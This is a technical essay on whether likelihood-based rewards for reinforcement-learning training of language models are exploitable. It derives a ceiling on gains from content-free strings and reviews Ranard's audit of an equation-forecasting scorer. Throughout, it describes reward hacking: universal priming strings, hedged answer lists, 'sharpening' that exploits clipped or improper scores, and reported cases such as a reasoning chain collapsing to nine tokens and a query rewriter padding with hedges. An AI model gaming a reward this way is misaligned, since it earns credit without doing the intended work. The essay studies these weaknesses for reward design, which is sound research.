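# What a failed adversarial search shows about the hackability of likelihood-based rewards

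## What is a likelihood-based reward, and what counts as hacking it?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probability of a text Y of T tokens following a prompt P is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it: p(Y | P) = ∏ₜ₌₁ᵀ p(yₜ | P, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). This figure comes from the same predictions the model uses to generate text, not from asking the model to judge Y.

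Such products shrink quickly, so researchers usually take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A text predicted with certainty has a log-probability of 0, and real texts have negative log-probabilities. Dividing the sum by T gives an average per token. Perplexity is the exponential of minus that average, so a perplexity of 4 corresponds to an even choice among four tokens at each step.

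A likelihood-based reward turns this measurement into a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) writes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more common. For arithmetic or code, a program can check the answer and assign the score. No such program exists for a long proof or the next chapter of a novel, but there is often a good reference text. So the trainer puts the policy's writing into the context of a language model (the scorer), places the reference answer Y after it, and measures how probable Y has become. The policy's writing is called the auxiliary string, Z, and may be a chain of reasoning, a plan or a direct prediction of Y.

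Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of reward sources, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. Likelihood rewards are hard to place on that scale. The reference answer is independent of the policy, but the reward also depends on how Z affects the scorer's predictions, and that effect is peculiar to one neural network.

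### The formulas

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares the main variants. The simplest is the log-probability, log p(Y | X, Z), where X is the question or other visible context. Dividing it by T gives the per-token average, which changes only how much long answers count relative to short ones. A third variant is the raw probability, p(Y | X, Z). *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it in the VeriFree method. A fourth, used in *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), is the average of the token probabilities, (1/T) Σ p(yₜ | X, Z, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

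If exactly one answer string is correct, using raw probability as the reward is easy to justify. p(Y | X, Z) is the chance that the model would write that string after Z, so it equals the expected reward from an exact-match checker. But for long answers, the reward is too small to be a useful training signal. Two hundred tokens at a probability of 0.8 each multiply out to about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. On a set of long proofs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training on raw probability left the answer's log-probability roughly unchanged, while training on log-probability improved it.

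The other methods build on the simpler ones. JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), starts from log-probability. Its multi-sample form averages the raw probability over a group of G reasoning chains before taking the logarithm: log[(1/G) Σ p(Y | X, Zᵢ)]. *NOVER* (2025) uses perplexity with a correction for the length of the reasoning, then rewards each attempt according to its rank among the others. VR-CLI, from *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025), measures the percentage by which a plan lowers the perplexity of a novel's real next chapter, 100 × [1 − PPL(Y | X, Z) / PPL(Y | X)], and converts it into stepped reward levels. An improvement below 0.05% gets no reward, and one of 2% gets the full reward.

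Those last two designs matter for hacking because both can reward small gains. A 2% fall in perplexity corresponds to a rise of only about 0.02 in average log-probability, and in a ranking, even a slight advantage can move an attempt up.

The likelihood lift compares the log-likelihood of Y with and without Z. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) defines it as (1/T) log p(Y | X, Z) − (1/T) log p(Y | X), and allows other baselines in the second term. Yu and colleagues also subtract the answer's score without any preceding reasoning, then limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. Subtracting a baseline makes scores comparable across questions of different difficulty. It does little against exploits, because the baseline is constant for any one question and so doesn't change which string scores best.

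### An answer of three tokens

Yu and colleagues illustrate how sensitive raw probability is with two sets of token probabilities, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). Suppose a scorer assigns the first set to a three-token answer on its own and the second once Z is in the context. The table also includes the score Ranard prefers, the clipped log-likelihood, which treats any token's log-probability below −2 as −2 so that a few very unlikely tokens cannot dominate the average.

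| Score | Without Z | With Z | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 | +1.61 |
| Average log-probability per token | −1.69 | −1.15 | +0.54 |
| Raw probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | five times higher |
| Average token probability | 0.537 | 0.550 | +0.013 |
| Perplexity | 5.41 | 3.17 | 41.5% lower |
| Average log-probability, clipped at −2 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 0 |

The likelihood lift is 0.54, all of it from one token whose probability rose from 1% to 5%. Z gets no reward under the clipped score because that token's probability is below the floor both before and after the change.

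Now suppose a different string leaves the first token at 0.01 and raises the second from 0.7 to 0.9. The log-probability rises by 0.25, about a sixth of the first string's increase. The average token probability rises by 0.067, five times as much as with the first string. The two rewards therefore rank the strings in opposite orders, so a failed search under one formula doesn't show that a search under another would fail, even with the same scorer and the same answers.

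### Frozen scorers and policies that score themselves

VeriFree, RLPR, JEPO and *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) all use the policy as its own scorer. *GeneralThinker* swaps the reference answer into the policy's response and sums the answer's token log-probabilities under the current weights. Gurung and Lapata score with a copy of the policy frozen at the start of training. *NOVER* uses a copy that moves a little towards the policy every 100 steps, to keep it from drifting out of line with the policy as it improves. Ranard separates the two roles completely by having commercial models such as GPT-5.5 write forecasts of hidden equations and a frozen open-weight model from another developer score them.

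When a policy scores itself, its reward can rise because it writes a better Z or because its weights shift to make Y more likely whatever Z contains. The training gradient that Tang and colleagues derive has a term for each effect. The first reinforces good reasoning, and the second trains the model directly on the reference answer. Zhou and colleagues object that the second term can reward bad reasoning. If a chain of thought concludes that seven apples remain and the reference says six, the update still pushes the model to write "6" after the faulty chain. VeriFree keeps this term but scales it by the answer's probability, which shrinks the effect. In one run by Kwiatkowski and colleagues on long proofs, the reward rose while the chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to about 9, and the final score matched that of ordinary supervised training with no reasoning.

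When the scorer is frozen, only Z can change the score. A search also has a fixed target, since a string that fails once against the frozen weights will fail every time. But any flaw in those weights remains throughout training.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar but distinct reward, a bonus for the likelihood of the policy's own response, which led to long, repetitive text. Repetition raises this bonus because the policy generates the text being scored, which is not the case when the reward scores a fixed reference answer.

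### Which strings are exploits?

On ordinary responses, these rewards track correctness rather well. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, reports that RLPR's average token probability reaches an area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 against human labels on general questions, meaning that a correct response outscores an incorrect one about nine times in ten. A rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a model trained as a checker 0.69. The known weakness on such text is that correct answers can score too low. For example, a policy whose reasoning leads to "1.6" may get little credit when the reference answer is "8/5". But these results are for responses that nobody selected for their effect on the scorer, and an exploit is an error in the other direction, a string that raises the reward without the information or reasoning that the designer meant to reward. This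 definition is easier to apply to some strings than to others.

The first case is a Z that contains the correct answer. In one of Ranard's toy cases, the hidden text is a sum of three symbols, and the prompt shows the scorer a completed equation before asking for the same equation again. With the right answer in the first copy, the average log-probability is −0.008, almost the maximum. This is intended behaviour, because the forecaster has not seen the hidden text and writing it down is the skill under test. But whether including the answer counts as hacking depends on what the reward is for. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rephrase questions so that a second model can reason through them. There, putting the answer into the rephrased question is a hack, and the training penalises it when the answer's perplexity drops too far.

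The clearest exploit is a content-free universal string, a fixed text used unchanged on many questions that carries no information about any particular answer beyond what the context already gives. It might work by putting the scorer into the right format or register. Ranard's toy case comes close to an example. Replacing an empty forecast with a sentence that only announced some equations involving sums raised the average log-probability from −3.31 to −1.95 and the clipped score from −1.54 to −1.10. The word "sums" is a hint about a single equation, but on a dataset made up entirely of sums it would not distinguish any answer from another, so rewarding it would reward no information about the answer. How large such gains can get on average is a separate and partly mathematical question.

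A genuine forecast with scorer-specific priming added is harder to classify. It consists of a sound prediction of Y followed by a phrase or odd run of characters that makes this particular scorer more confident in copying the prediction. The string carries information, so it isn't fraudulent, but it scores higher than the forecast deserves. We can't isolate the exploit by subtracting the forecast's share of the score, because there is no neutral wording of the forecast to subtract. Writing a predicted equation in the author's own notation also raises the score, and most people would call that a better forecast. Testing the priming alone can miss the exploit, because the parts interact. For example, an instruction to repeat the line above exactly produces no gain when there is no line above it. Ranard grants that the true answer is not "a formal supremum" over possible strings, so a primed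 answer might outscore the bare answer.

The hedged list is hard for a different reason. Suppose a policy has narrowed the answer to two equally likely candidates. If it commits to one, say the scorer gives that candidate a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.01. If it lists both, each gets 0.48. Under raw probability, both strategies have an expected reward of 0.48. Under log-probability, committing averages −2.33 and hedging averages −0.73, because the log-probability of a confident miss is so low. Clipping at −2 raises the average for committing to −1.03, which is still below hedging's −0.73.

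Whether listing several candidate answers counts as an exploit depends on what the reward is meant to train. A forecaster who is torn between answers should say so, and log-probability is a standard way to reward forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider it an advantage of log-probability training that the resulting models give some probability to every plausible answer and avoid being confidently wrong. But if the aim is to train a model to work out which candidate is right, a list earns much of the reward without the model doing so. In *CoRe* (2026), a system that rewrites video-search queries, the policy learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant. This slightly raised its relevance reward, and the developers classed it as reward hacking. The length of the list also matters. Narrowing a thousand plausible answers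 to ten provides real information, while listing every option in a multiple-choice question only repeats the question. Lists range by degrees from informative hedging to no content at all, and the designer has to decide where to draw the line.

### Three things "not hackable" can mean

The existence claim, which is the strongest, is that for a given scorer, dataset and set of allowed strings, no string raises the reward by more than a stated amount unless it carries the information it should. This includes strings nobody has tried.

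The search claim is that a particular procedure, run with a particular budget and starting point, found no such string. Whether this is true depends on the procedure as much as on the reward, so the claim can hold for any reward if the search is weak enough.

The training claim is a prediction that a policy trained on this reward will not learn to write exploits. Whether it holds depends on how likely the policy is to write them before training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about best-of-n selection, which draws n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. The chance of finding a rare exploit this way depends on its probability under the original model and on the number of draws. If one response in a million contains the exploit, ten thousand draws have about a 1% chance of including it, and ten million are almost certain to. Reinforcement learning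 can make the exploit more likely to appear than these figures suggest, because drawing it once makes it more common in the next round.

With a frozen scorer, the existence claim implies the other two, provided that its set of strings includes everything the search and the policy could produce. Neither the search claim nor the training claim implies the existence claim, and either can fail while the other holds. A search guided by the scorer's gradients might find twenty tokens of gibberish that a policy trained on ordinary prose would almost never write. Or the search might try only short gibberish, find nothing, and miss a wordy habit of hedging that the policy learns early in training. If the policy scores itself, the existence claim no longer applies after the next update, because that update replaces the weights the claim was about.

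Even a thorough search confined to content-free strings does not test primed forecasts or hedged lists. Ranard's audit of May 2026 compared forecasts with a few fixed controls, so it does not support even a claim about what a search over optimised strings would find. Ranard describes it as "not a complete reward-hackability proof".

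## How much could a string with no information gain?

For the plain log-probability reward, information theory limits the average gain from a content-free string. The limit applies to every such string, so this part of the existence claim needs no search. But its value is hard to measure, and it does not hold for several of the scores that designers use.

### Deriving the ceiling

A context X can have more than one continuation Y, and the true distribution, p(Y | X), gives how often each would occur. The scorer has its own distribution, q(Y | X), which becomes q(Y | X, Z) when a string Z is added to the context. Z carries no information if Y is independent of Z given X, meaning that someone who knew the true distribution would not change their forecast after reading Z. A fixed string used on every question always meets this condition.

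The entropy of Y given X, H(Y | X) = −Σ p(y | X) log p(y | X), is the average surprise (negative log-probability) of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities p. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. By Gibbs' inequality, Σ p log q ≤ Σ p log p, with equality only when q = p, so no other report q has a lower average surprise. The difference between the two sides is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which measures how far the scorer's probabilities q are from the true ones. The scorer's expected log-probability is therefore −H(Y | X) − KL(p ‖ q).

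An uninformative Z leaves p unchanged, so the entropy cancels when we subtract the score without Z from the score with it:

average lift = KL(p ‖ q without Z) − KL(p ‖ q with Z) ≤ KL(p ‖ q without Z).

The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) proves the first half of this for a method that rewards a model for thoughts that make the next token of ordinary text more likely. With the thought held fixed, the expected reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, where cross-entropy is the sum of entropy and KL divergence.

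Suppose a context has two possible answers, A with a true probability of 0.9 and B with 0.1, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. Without any string, the scorer gives A a probability of only 0.6. The table shows what happens as a content-free string makes the scorer more confident in A.

| Scorer's probability for A | Expected log-probability | Average lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no string) | −0.551 | 0 |
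| 0.8 | −0.362 | +0.190 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | +0.226 |
| 0.99 | −0.470 | +0.082 |
| 0.999 | −0.692 | −0.140 |

The gain peaks at 0.226, the KL divergence between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), when the scorer assigns the true probabilities. Confidence beyond that lowers the gain because each rare B answer then incurs a very large penalty.

If Z does carry information, the ceiling rises by the mutual information between Z and Y given X, which is how much knowing Z reduces the entropy of Y: I(Z; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z). Suppose a forecaster can pick out 80% of the questions as certain to have answer A, and knows that the other 20% are an even toss-up. The remaining entropy is 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.139, so the forecasts reduce entropy by 0.186 nats on average, and the ceiling becomes 0.226 + 0.186 = 0.413. A forecaster who always knew the answer would remove all the surprise, raising the ceiling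 to 0.551.

### Headroom is error that a string can repair

Headroom is the largest average lift that a content-free string could produce. By the derivation, it cannot exceed the scorer's error. It may be much smaller, because a string can reduce that error only by changing the input, and a universal string must use the same words for every question.

Some of this error is unrelated to the scorer's knowledge. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports an experiment on language models of about 120 million parameters. Models trained with a special start token always in first position had a validation loss (the average surprise per token) of 2.69 with that token and 7.56 without it. One meaningless token therefore lowered the loss by 4.87 nats per token of text, a 130-fold reduction in perplexity. For models trained without a fixed start token, adding one made almost no difference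 (2.69 against 2.70).

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in Llama-2-13B. When the model kept only the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens as well lowered it to 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60. Models learn to direct spare attention to the first positions, whatever tokens are there, and predict text far worse when those positions are removed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the value of such tokens as "structural rather than informational".

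It is easy to leave out the start token by mistake, and the headroom would then be enormous. A well-formed prompt removes this part of the error. If a search does find a universal string, the designer can likewise put it into every prompt, including the baseline, so that a policy gains little by writing it again.

Error from too little computation is harder to deal with. Shannon's theory assumes an observer who can work out everything that follows from X, but a scorer has only a fixed number of layers to process each token. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message holds as much information in Shannon's sense as the plain text. A reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it, so decrypting it creates information the reader can use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) likewise argues that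 computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power.

When a reward is applied to reasoning and the policy sees only X, whatever the policy writes comes from X and the randomness of sampling, so it is independent of Y given X. By Shannon's measure, even a flawless derivation then adds no more information about Y than a row of dots, and all of its lift comes from reducing the scorer's error. This is also true of the thoughts in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' method, which depend only on the preceding text but are evidently useful. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way raised its average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, compared with 30.9 for ordinary continued training on the same tokens.

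For questions with a single correct answer, the ceiling hardly limits the gain. The true distribution puts all its probability on that answer, so the entropy is zero and all of the scorer's surprisal counts as error. An answer whose log-probability is −5.07 without Z has a ceiling of 5.07, and a string that states the answer would come close to it. The ceiling can't distinguish good reasoning from priming, or from filler tokens that only give the scorer more steps of computation. It is more informative for tasks such as Ranard's, where many continuations are plausible and the forecasters read 10,000 characters of the paper, most of which the scorer isn't given, so a forecast can also carry information in Shannon's sense.

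The definition of usable information suggests a better way to separate information from other sources of gain. Xu and colleagues compare the best predictor in an allowed family that sees Z with the best one that does not. If Z is independent of the target, it adds exactly zero usable information, because the best predictor without it is already as good as the family permits. A likelihood reward, however, uses a single frozen scorer whose prompt nobody has optimised. The most a universal string could gain is therefore the difference between that scorer's performance with the best fixed string and its performance without one.

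### Why fine-tuning can't show that headroom is small

To estimate the ceiling before relying on it, a designer could fine-tune a copy of the scorer on similar texts, without any forecasts, and measure how much its log-probability improves on held-out texts. Entropy cancels again, so the improvement equals the original scorer's KL divergence minus the fine-tuned copy's. The original scorer's divergence must therefore be at least as large as the improvement. We don't know how much larger, because measuring the copy's divergence would require knowing the true entropy of the texts, and nobody knows that for physics papers, for example.

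If fine-tuning improves the score by 0.1 nats per token, the ceiling is at least 0.1, but a lack of improvement might only mean that the fine-tuning was poor. Even a large improvement doesn't show that some string could match it, because training can change a scorer in ways that no prompt can. Ranard's fine-tuned control gained 0.200 over an empty prompt, but this doesn't directly measure even the lower bound, because both its training and its evaluation used the clipped score.

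If an experimenter samples the answers from the scorer itself, at its unmodified probabilities and with no Z in the context, the scorer's distribution is the true one. The scorer then has no error, and the ceiling on the gain in log-probability reward is zero. If a fixed string reliably raised the log-probability of fresh answers sampled this way, that would indicate a mistake in the experiment. With any other score, the same test would isolate gains that don't come from the scorer's error.

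### The ceiling applies to averages

In the two-answer example, the best content-free string raises the log-probability by 0.405, almost twice the ceiling, when the answer is A and lowers it by 1.386 when the answer is B. A large gain on one question therefore doesn't prove an exploit. Similarly, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that usable information can be negative for a single item, although its average can't be.

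Rewards that depend on the ordering of attempts, or ignore the size of a loss, can make this a real weakness. Suppose a scorer already gives A its correct probability of 0.9, so the ceiling is zero, and a phrase raises that probability to 0.99. The phrase loses 0.144 nats on average, but it improves the score on nine questions out of ten. Under a ranking like the one in *NOVER*, an attempt with the phrase would therefore usually beat an otherwise identical attempt without it. The stepped reward of Gurung and Lapata has a similar weakness, because it gives zero both to a plan that makes the chapter far less likely and to a plan with no effect. Their chapters are thousands of tokens long, though, so gains and losses on individual tokens should largely cancel before the steps apply.

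If a search picks its string after looking at a set of answers, the string can encode information about those answers. By the same inequality, the expected extra gain summed over the whole set is at most the logarithm of the number of strings the search could have chosen. For 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000, that limit is 20 × ln(150,000), or about 238 nats. Spread over ten answers of 100 tokens each, it comes to 0.24 nats per token, which could easily be mistaken for an exploit, but over a thousand such answers it is only 0.0024. Testing the string on fresh questions removes the problem.

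### Scores that reward overconfidence

The derivation depends on a score for which honest probabilities are the best possible report. Statisticians call such a score proper, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), these scores became a principled way to assess forecasts during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

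*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a 1979 theorem by Bernardo about scores that depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Under regularity conditions, such a score is proper only if it equals a constant times the log-probability, plus a term the forecaster can't affect. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) restates the result for language models. Likelihood rewards generally use only the probabilities of the reference tokens, so replacing the logarithm with a function that penalizes low probabilities less usually makes the reward improper.

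Clipping, for example, can reward overconfidence. Suppose two tokens have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and log-probabilities are clipped at a floor of −2. A scorer that reports the true probabilities gets an expected score of 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.295. If it instead gives the likelier token a probability of 1, it gets 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2. The unlikely token scores −2 in both cases, because the log-probability of 0.1 is −2.3, already below the floor, so the scorer loses nothing by giving that token no probability.

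With two possible tokens, putting full confidence in the likelier one scores better on average than predicting the true probabilities once that token's true probability exceeds about 0.69. In a real vocabulary, the threshold can be much lower, because the floor of −2 corresponds to a probability of 13.5%, and every token given a lower probability gets the same score as an impossible one. For example, if the most likely token has a true probability of 0.3 and no other token reaches 13.5%, full confidence in that token still scores better than the true probabilities.

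A string could earn a reward just by concentrating the scorer's probability on whatever it already rates as likely. This sharpening exploit requires no knowledge of the answer, and it works even on a scorer with no error, where the log-probability ceiling is zero. On such a scorer, it can add at most 1/e, or about 0.37 per token, under the most favorable probabilities. That is large compared with the 0.201 that the best forecasts in Ranard's main comparison gained over an equal length of nearby source text. Whether any string sharpens a given scorer this effectively is an empirical question.

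In the same comparison, forecasts by GPT-5.4 nano, a weaker model, raised the clipped score by 0.108 but lowered the unclipped log-probability by 0.048. When a forecast matches the paper for several tokens, the scorer assigns high probability to the forecast's next token, so it gives the paper's token a low probability where the two differ. Clipping removes most of the penalty for that token, as Ranard intended, since the difference may be only an equivalent way of writing the same equation. These forecasts carry information, so they are not examples of the exploit, but they show that a string can raise the clipped score while lowering the unclipped one, as one would expect if clipping reduces the penalty for overconfidence.

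Ranard also tried other softened scores and found that the models mostly kept the same order. This does little to rule out sharpening, because those scores also reward overconfidence. With true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, minus the square root of the surprise averages −0.444 for honestly reporting 0.9 and −0.290 for reporting 0.998. Another of the alternatives, −log(1 + surprise), averages −0.210 for the honest report and −0.178 for reporting 0.97.

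Average token probability has no floor, but it rewards overconfidence even when the evidence is weak. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, reporting them gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while assigning probability 1 to the likelier outcome gives 0.6. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows that for yes-or-no events, the best report under this score is 1 when the true probability is above one half and 0 when it is below.

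Training results from Kwiatkowski and colleagues fit this pattern. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a Llama model trained on raw probability and one trained on log-probability were about equally accurate when they always chose the most likely token (44.2% and 43.3%). But perplexity on the reference answers was 7.14 for the model trained on raw probability and 2.21 for the other. Raw probability barely distinguishes between a wrong answer held with 99% confidence and one held with 100%, so it does little to discourage the model from becoming certain. In these runs, the policy scored its own outputs. With a frozen scorer, the policy would have to find words that made the scorer more certain.

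The sharpening in that experiment can be defended if the aim is to produce the correct answer as often as possible, because a model should then commit to its best guess, and raw probability rewards it for doing so. That defence doesn't apply when a frozen scorer becomes more confident because of text it didn't write, since the policy has then contributed nothing to the guess.

A string with no information can gain a little even under the unclipped likelihood lift, because the lift divides by the length of the answer. Brehmer and Gneiting note that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper, and that the best report then shifts probability towards the heavily weighted outcomes, which here are the short answers. If a question has two equally likely answers, of 5 and 20 tokens, the best report gives the short one 0.8, and a string that suggests a short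 answer can gain up to 0.024 per token on a scorer whose probabilities were exactly right. Using the total log-probability removes this gain, as does scoring a fixed number of tokens.

A designer who wants both a bounded penalty and a proper score can use the Brier score. For each token, it penalises the squared distance between the scorer's whole distribution and the outcome, so the penalty per token is never more than 2. If the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.9 and 0.1, reporting them honestly scores −0.18 on average, while reporting full confidence in the likelier outcome scores −0.20. The argument for the ceiling still holds with squared distance in place of KL divergence, as long as the number of scored tokens is fixed. However, the scorer has to supply a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, not only for the tokens of the reference answer.

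## What has been tested on a frozen likelihood scorer?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a search that optimises auxiliary strings directly against a frozen scorer of a fixed reference answer. The closest work is Ranard's audit of May 2026, which tested how much of a good forecast's lift a few shortcuts could reproduce without any forecasting. The strongest shortcut was fine-tuning the scorer itself, which Ranard argued stands in for a wide range of strings that a policy might discover.

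### The equation benchmark

The test material is 1,363 equation endings from 138 recent papers in quantum physics, high-energy theory and mathematical physics. A script cuts each displayed equation at an operator or relation sign in its middle third, and the remaining 50 to 400 characters of LaTeX (the typesetting code) become the reference answer. The set includes at most one ending per equation and ten per paper. Ranard removed 17 cases in which the ending appeared word for word in the text the forecaster would read.

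The forecasters were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, at several levels of reasoning effort. Each received 10,000 characters of the paper and the start of the equation, then wrote a guess at the rest. The two scorers, Qwen3-8B with 8 billion parameters and Kimi K2.6 with a trillion, did not receive the 10,000 characters.

The scorer reads a prompt (the scaffold) that shows the equation twice. The heading "First equation" is followed by the visible start and the forecast. The heading "Same equation" is followed by the visible start again, and the scorer then assigns probabilities to the true ending. This layout makes copying the first version the natural way to continue, so an accurate forecast raises the probability of the true ending. A partly wrong forecast can help too. In a toy case, the true ending was X + A + B and the forecast was X + B + A. After "X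 + A +", Qwen3-8B gave the final B a probability of 0.993 with the forecast and 0.644 without it.

The table shows the average lift of the forecasts over nearby source text of about the same length, with each token's log-probability clipped at −2. The standard errors are all about 0.006.

| Forecaster | Qwen3-8B | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.166 | 0.132 |
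| Opus 4.7, medium effort | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high effort | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low effort | 0.080 | 0.049 |

More reasoning raised the lift within every model family. Both scorers ranked the forecasters in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to come from a quirk of one scorer. The agreement is weaker evidence about exploits, because none of the forecasters was trying to exploit either scorer.

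### The ladder of controls

For the audit, Ranard used Qwen3-8B as the scorer and GPT-5.5 at high effort as the forecaster. The baseline was the two-copy prompt with the forecast left blank.

| Condition | Lift over the empty scaffold | Standard error | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby source text, about the forecast's length | 0.096 | 0.006 | 731 |
| Three times as much source text | 0.164 | 0.007 | 731 |
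| Fine-tuned scorer, no forecast | 0.200 | 0.017 | 220 |
| GPT-5.5 forecast | 0.298 | 0.010 | 731 |
| True ending in place of the forecast | 0.569 | 0.013 | 731 |

The two source-text conditions drop the two-copy layout. The scorer reads the source text, then the start of the equation once, then the true ending, so these figures don't measure what a policy could gain by filling its own slot with nearby text. In a pilot, Ranard did put the same text into the forecast's slot, and it scored no better than an empty slot, so the simplest kind of context stuffing seems to be worthless under this reward. This makes sense because the two-copy layout encourages copying, and copying unrelated text gains little.

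Source text also carries some information, because it shows which symbols the author is using. Without it, the scorer gets only the start of the equation. In one of Ranard's examples, much of the same algebra appeared in the paper just before the equation. The source text scored −0.245 there and GPT-5.5's forecast −0.279, compared with −0.566 for the empty scaffold.

For the fine-tuned control, Ranard trained Qwen3-8B to predict equation endings from the paper's text without a forecast, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen model. The training objective was based on the clipped score, and the test used 220 equations from 25 papers that were not in the training set. The original scorer with GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the fine-tuned scorer by 0.082, with a standard error of 0.013, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts,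 the original scorer did not beat the control.

The margin of 0.082 is smaller than the difference between the table's two averages because the averages come from different sets of equations. On the 220 equations, GPT-5.5's lift over the empty scaffold must have been about 0.282. The fine-tuned scorer reproduced 71% of that lift without a forecast.

### Can fine-tuning stand in for a search over strings?

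Ranard reasons that fine-tuning should be able to match any gain a priming string achieves by showing the scorer what kind of text to expect. A priming string changes the scorer's input, while fine-tuning changes its weights, which is generally more flexible, and gradient descent can find good changes automatically. A forecast that beats the fine-tuned scorer would then owe its lift to something other than priming.

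For no content-free string to match GPT-5.5, every such string must gain less than 0.282. Ranard infers this by treating the 0.200 that this adapter gained as an upper limit for strings. But the greater flexibility of weights would show only that the best string gains no more than the best possible adapter. A poorly trained adapter can fall well short of the best one, so some string might still gain more than 0.200.

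Some theory suggests that strings are weaker than weight changes. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analyse an attention layer, where each position takes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see. If a token added at the front takes a share α of a position's attention, the layer's output there changes from t to αv + (1 − α)t, where v depends only on the added token. Attention to every other token shrinks by the same factor, so the added token can't change which of two other tokens gets more attention in that layer, whereas a change to the weights can.

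The paper's experiments on small transformers show the practical effect. One model was trained to sort digits in ascending order, then adapted to sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on the new task, while a trained prefix reached 0%. Another model had learned four tasks, and a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. A prefix also combined two known skills into a new task with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits. A LoRA adapter reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%. These prefixes were vectors inserted at every layer, which can do everything a text string can do and more, so their failures apply to strings as well.

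On this account, a prompt mostly selects among things the model can already do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) presents a similar view, treating the prompt as evidence. In one example, a model is trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. More flips in the prompt narrow its estimate towards a single bias, so no sequence of flips makes it the best predictor for a mixture of two particular coins. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in place of real tokens, improved its predictions but did not overcome this limit. Changing the weights gives more freedom than changing the prompt. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that prompt tuning a single-layer transformer can't fit some datasets of just two examples.

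Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with the right prefix can approximate any continuous function on a sphere. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) gets a similar result for a wide class of functions, even when the attention layer's weights are random. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

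The theorems show that strings aren't weak in every possible transformer, but they don't show that a hundred characters could reprogram Qwen3-8B. The first and third results use weights designed for the purpose, and the first two use prefix vectors that may not correspond to any text. The prefixes can also be extremely long. In the 2024 paper by Petrov and colleagues, the length that guarantees an error of ε grows like ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²), where m is the dimension of the sphere and must be at least 8. At m = 8, halving the error multiplies that length by about 2³⁷⁸. Whether strings are weak in a particular scorer depends on its weights, so it has to be measured.

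There are also reasons to doubt that an adapter can do everything a string can in Ranard's setup, starting with the string's position. Petrov and colleagues' 2023 results mostly concern text placed before the content. They leave open whether text placed after it is more powerful, which is possible because the model's internal representation of later text depends on what it has already read. In Ranard's scaffold, Z comes after the first copy of the equation's start, so the scorer can use Z's tokens to process that start before it reaches the answer. The fine-tuned control has no such extra tokens.

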